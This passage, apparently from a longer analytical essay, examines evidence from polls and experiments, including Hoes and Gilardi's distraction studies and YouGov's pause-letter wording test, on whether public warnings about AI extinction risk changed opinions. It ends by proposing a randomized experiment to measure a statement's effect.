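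This is some evidence that the letters did not lead the public to look for remedies, but the search terms were narrow. Someone who had read about the pause letter would more likely search for "Musk AI letter" than "AI extinction". Search charts also usually show each month relative to the highest peak, so one very large peak can make earlier ones almost invisible. The data also end before the autumn of 2026, when Coxon's posts alone drew more views than most news stories do.

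AI also ranked low among the public's priorities. In June 2025, Trippenbach's team surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but did not put it in their top two. Perhaps they thought nothing could be done, or perhaps they had never considered the question before the pollster asked it.

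Critics of the 2023 statements feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. There was little sign of this in the following months. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the spring of 2023 than in the months before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years; its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most dangerous models.

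The Bletchley summit suggests that the warnings did draw attention away from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Its British organizers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. More importantly, ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI at the time. Data on searches and grants therefore can't rule out that interest in present harms rose by less than it would have without the letters.

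### Why changes over time are weak evidence

The largest jump in the table is in Pew's figures, where the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. Both of the main 2023 statements were published in that period, but in the same months GPT-4 was released, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and tens of millions of people talked to a chatbot for the first time.

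Using AI may have made people worry about it. In April 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Younger people were more worried in general and probably used the tools more, so the gap doesn't prove that use causes concern, but it shows that concern could have spread as people took up the tools, even without a letter. YouGov's polls can't show whether it did, because the firm first asked the question after the pause letter was in the news.

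Rethink Priorities came closer to isolating the effect of one statement, because it asked about daily worry both in April 2023 and just after the extinction statement. In April, 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all, compared with 68 percent in June. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The extinction statement therefore did not noticeably increase the country's daily worry in its first few days. It may have had other effects that a question about daily worry would miss, such as making the fear seem more respectable.

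### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction

The best evidence on changing minds comes from two political scientists in Zurich, who tested the distraction claim directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024;
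- 4,800 Americans in June 2024.

One group of participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

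Participants then rated the dangers and benefits of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

The extinction headlines raised readers' average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point while the rest stayed the same. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31 points, but that increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons.

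They found no consistent sign that the same headlines made immediate harms seem less serious. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than the group that read nothing, by 0.18 points out of five. The later experiments gave mixed results:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
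| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The fall of 0.42 points is what critics of the extinction statement would have predicted. It narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence after adjustment, and it did not reappear in June with a larger American sample. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. If none of the effects were real, and they had made no adjustment, about three or four would still have passed the usual 5 percent test by luck:

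69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

One borderline result that didn't replicate is therefore poor support for the distraction claim. The evidence that the headlines raised fears of extinction also has a weakness. Hoes and Gilardi report that increase for their question about capability, which they recognized mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. The headlines clearly affected people's answers, but it is less clear whether people came to think extinction was more likely or that it would be worse.

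Whether readers can worry about two things at once was also only part of the critics' concern. Some were concerned about regulators, funders and editors, who have limited time, money and space. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, but the extinction headlines in the experiments didn't replace any other stories. Hoes was suitably careful in saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, as quoted in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

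### Studies without a comparison group

Other researchers have asked people the same questions before and after a warning and report larger changes. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know about such dangers, showed 500 American and Dutch adults a news article or video about AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, according to the group's *Paper Summary*. Videos had more effect than articles.

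In April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 300 Americans, in batches of 50, about the pause letter's request that labs stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Support for the request rose from 24 to 39 percent. It reached 54 percent among those who had watched television interviews with Stuart Russell or Gary Marcus, both of whom had signed the letter, but fell after a Fox News item.

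Participants in a study like this can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, because they answer the same question before and after watching an expert explain that AI might kill everyone. Some will change their answer to be agreeable, or because the video has temporarily put the danger at the front of their minds. When a commenter asked about the small sample, the group replied that large changes show up even in small samples. That is true, but a larger sample would not have shown how people answer the second time after watching an unrelated video.

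The same problem affects the survey at Harvard in March 2026. The event began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

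The audience's average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from broad ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

Most of the people who changed their estimates were new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups were tiny, but if the pattern is real, a warning has most of its effect the first time someone hears it, and each new statement will persuade fewer people than the last.

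The survey also included CAIS's 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93 percent of respondents agreed with it, so that share could not rise much, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. Soares also helped write up the results, and he and Kestin acknowledged that the audience was self-selected and may have felt some pressure to give higher answers.

### Which warnings move people to act

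A changed opinion is of limited use to a campaign organizer unless it leads to a letter, a vote or a protest. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about which messages would make them act. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025, ending the day before the superintelligence statement came out. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and said which was most likely and which was least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

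Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The pattern held in nearly every demographic group, although 18- to 24-year-olds put existential risk fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They are not neutral, because their result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to mobilize the public on everyday concerns to get rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. But they count themselves among those who fear AI could kill everyone, so they had no reason to want the extinction message to fail.

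The design of the test limits it more than their motives do. It ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people each message would persuade. People are also poor judges of what would get them to act. Three messages are too few to represent a theme. One unpopular line about a chatbot therapist lowered the score for mental health, and the same could have happened to existential risk.

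None of the messages was a real, signed public statement. That matters because organizers rely heavily on signatories' names to persuade people. A warning that AI could end humanity may seem more credible from Geoffrey Hinton than from a stranger.

### The nearest thing to a test of a real letter

YouGov came close to testing the effect of a real letter, more or less by accident. Its first poll on the pause had introduced the question by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69 percent of Americans supported it. Some people suspected that this introduction had produced the answer. In its next poll, on 7 to 11 April 2023, YouGov therefore randomly gave 1,000 people one of three versions:

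| Version of the question | Support a six-month pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| The letter, its 1,000 signatories and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

Mentioning the letter raised support by 4 points, and adding the critics took away 1. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. That may be right, but the poll was too small to be sure. If a third of the sample saw each version, the margin of error on the difference between the top two rows is about 7.5 points:

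1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 333) ≈ 0.075

The true effect could have been anything from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 11.5 points. A rise near the top of that range would be a big success for a campaign.

Even a precise estimate would have been hard to interpret. The longer version mentioned both the number of signatories, without naming any, and their fears, so the effects of the two couldn't be separated. The experiment also measured the effect of reminding people about the letter, because many in the group that saw no mention of it must already have known about it after more than a week of press coverage.

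### The experiment that nobody has run

No one appears to have published an experiment that showed a random group of people one of the real AI statements with its signatories and compared them with people who had not seen it. It would not be difficult. Researchers could divide participants into four groups, who would read:

- an unrelated text of similar length;
- the statement alone;
- the statement with the names and positions of academic signatories;
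- the statement with the names and positions of company executives.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the warning's text, and comparing the others would show how much the signatories' names add. The last group would also help test the suspicion that warnings from AI companies sound like advertising. Researchers could add a group that also read an opposing letter, such as the one in which British computing professionals denied that AI was an existential threat, since people often hear both sides in real life.

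The researchers should first ask participants what they think AI experts believe. If those guesses don't change, something else must have caused any change in participants' own views. The researchers should then ask for participants' own estimates of the risk, their trust in scientists, and their support for a specific policy whose drawbacks are stated. Giving participants a chance to write to a legislator would show whether any were willing to act. The researchers would also need to ask again a few weeks later, which none of the studies so far has done.

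The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups when a share *p* of people agree, each group needs roughly:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

If about 60 percent of people agree with a statement, an experiment needs about 1,500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, or 6,000 people across four groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost twice as many.

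Nearly everyone has now heard that AI might be dangerous, so an experiment on an old statement would measure only the effect of one more warning. The organizers of the next statement could partly avoid this problem by showing the text and many of the signatories' names to a random sample of people in the week before publication. They would also learn whether the statement changed people's opinions before releasing it, but they would risk a leak like the one that spoiled the launch of the pause letter.

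An experiment on the public would not measure how a statement affects what experts believe about one another. That would require asking AI researchers, before and after a statement, how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are.

Rethink Priorities asked the American public a similar pair of questions in April 2023. About 9 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, but the average guess was that 18 percent of the population thought so. People appear to have overestimated one another's fears, though some may have hidden their own, which would also produce this gap. AI researchers had more to lose by speaking up in 2023, so they could well have underestimated one another's fears, but nobody seems to have collected their guesses at the time.
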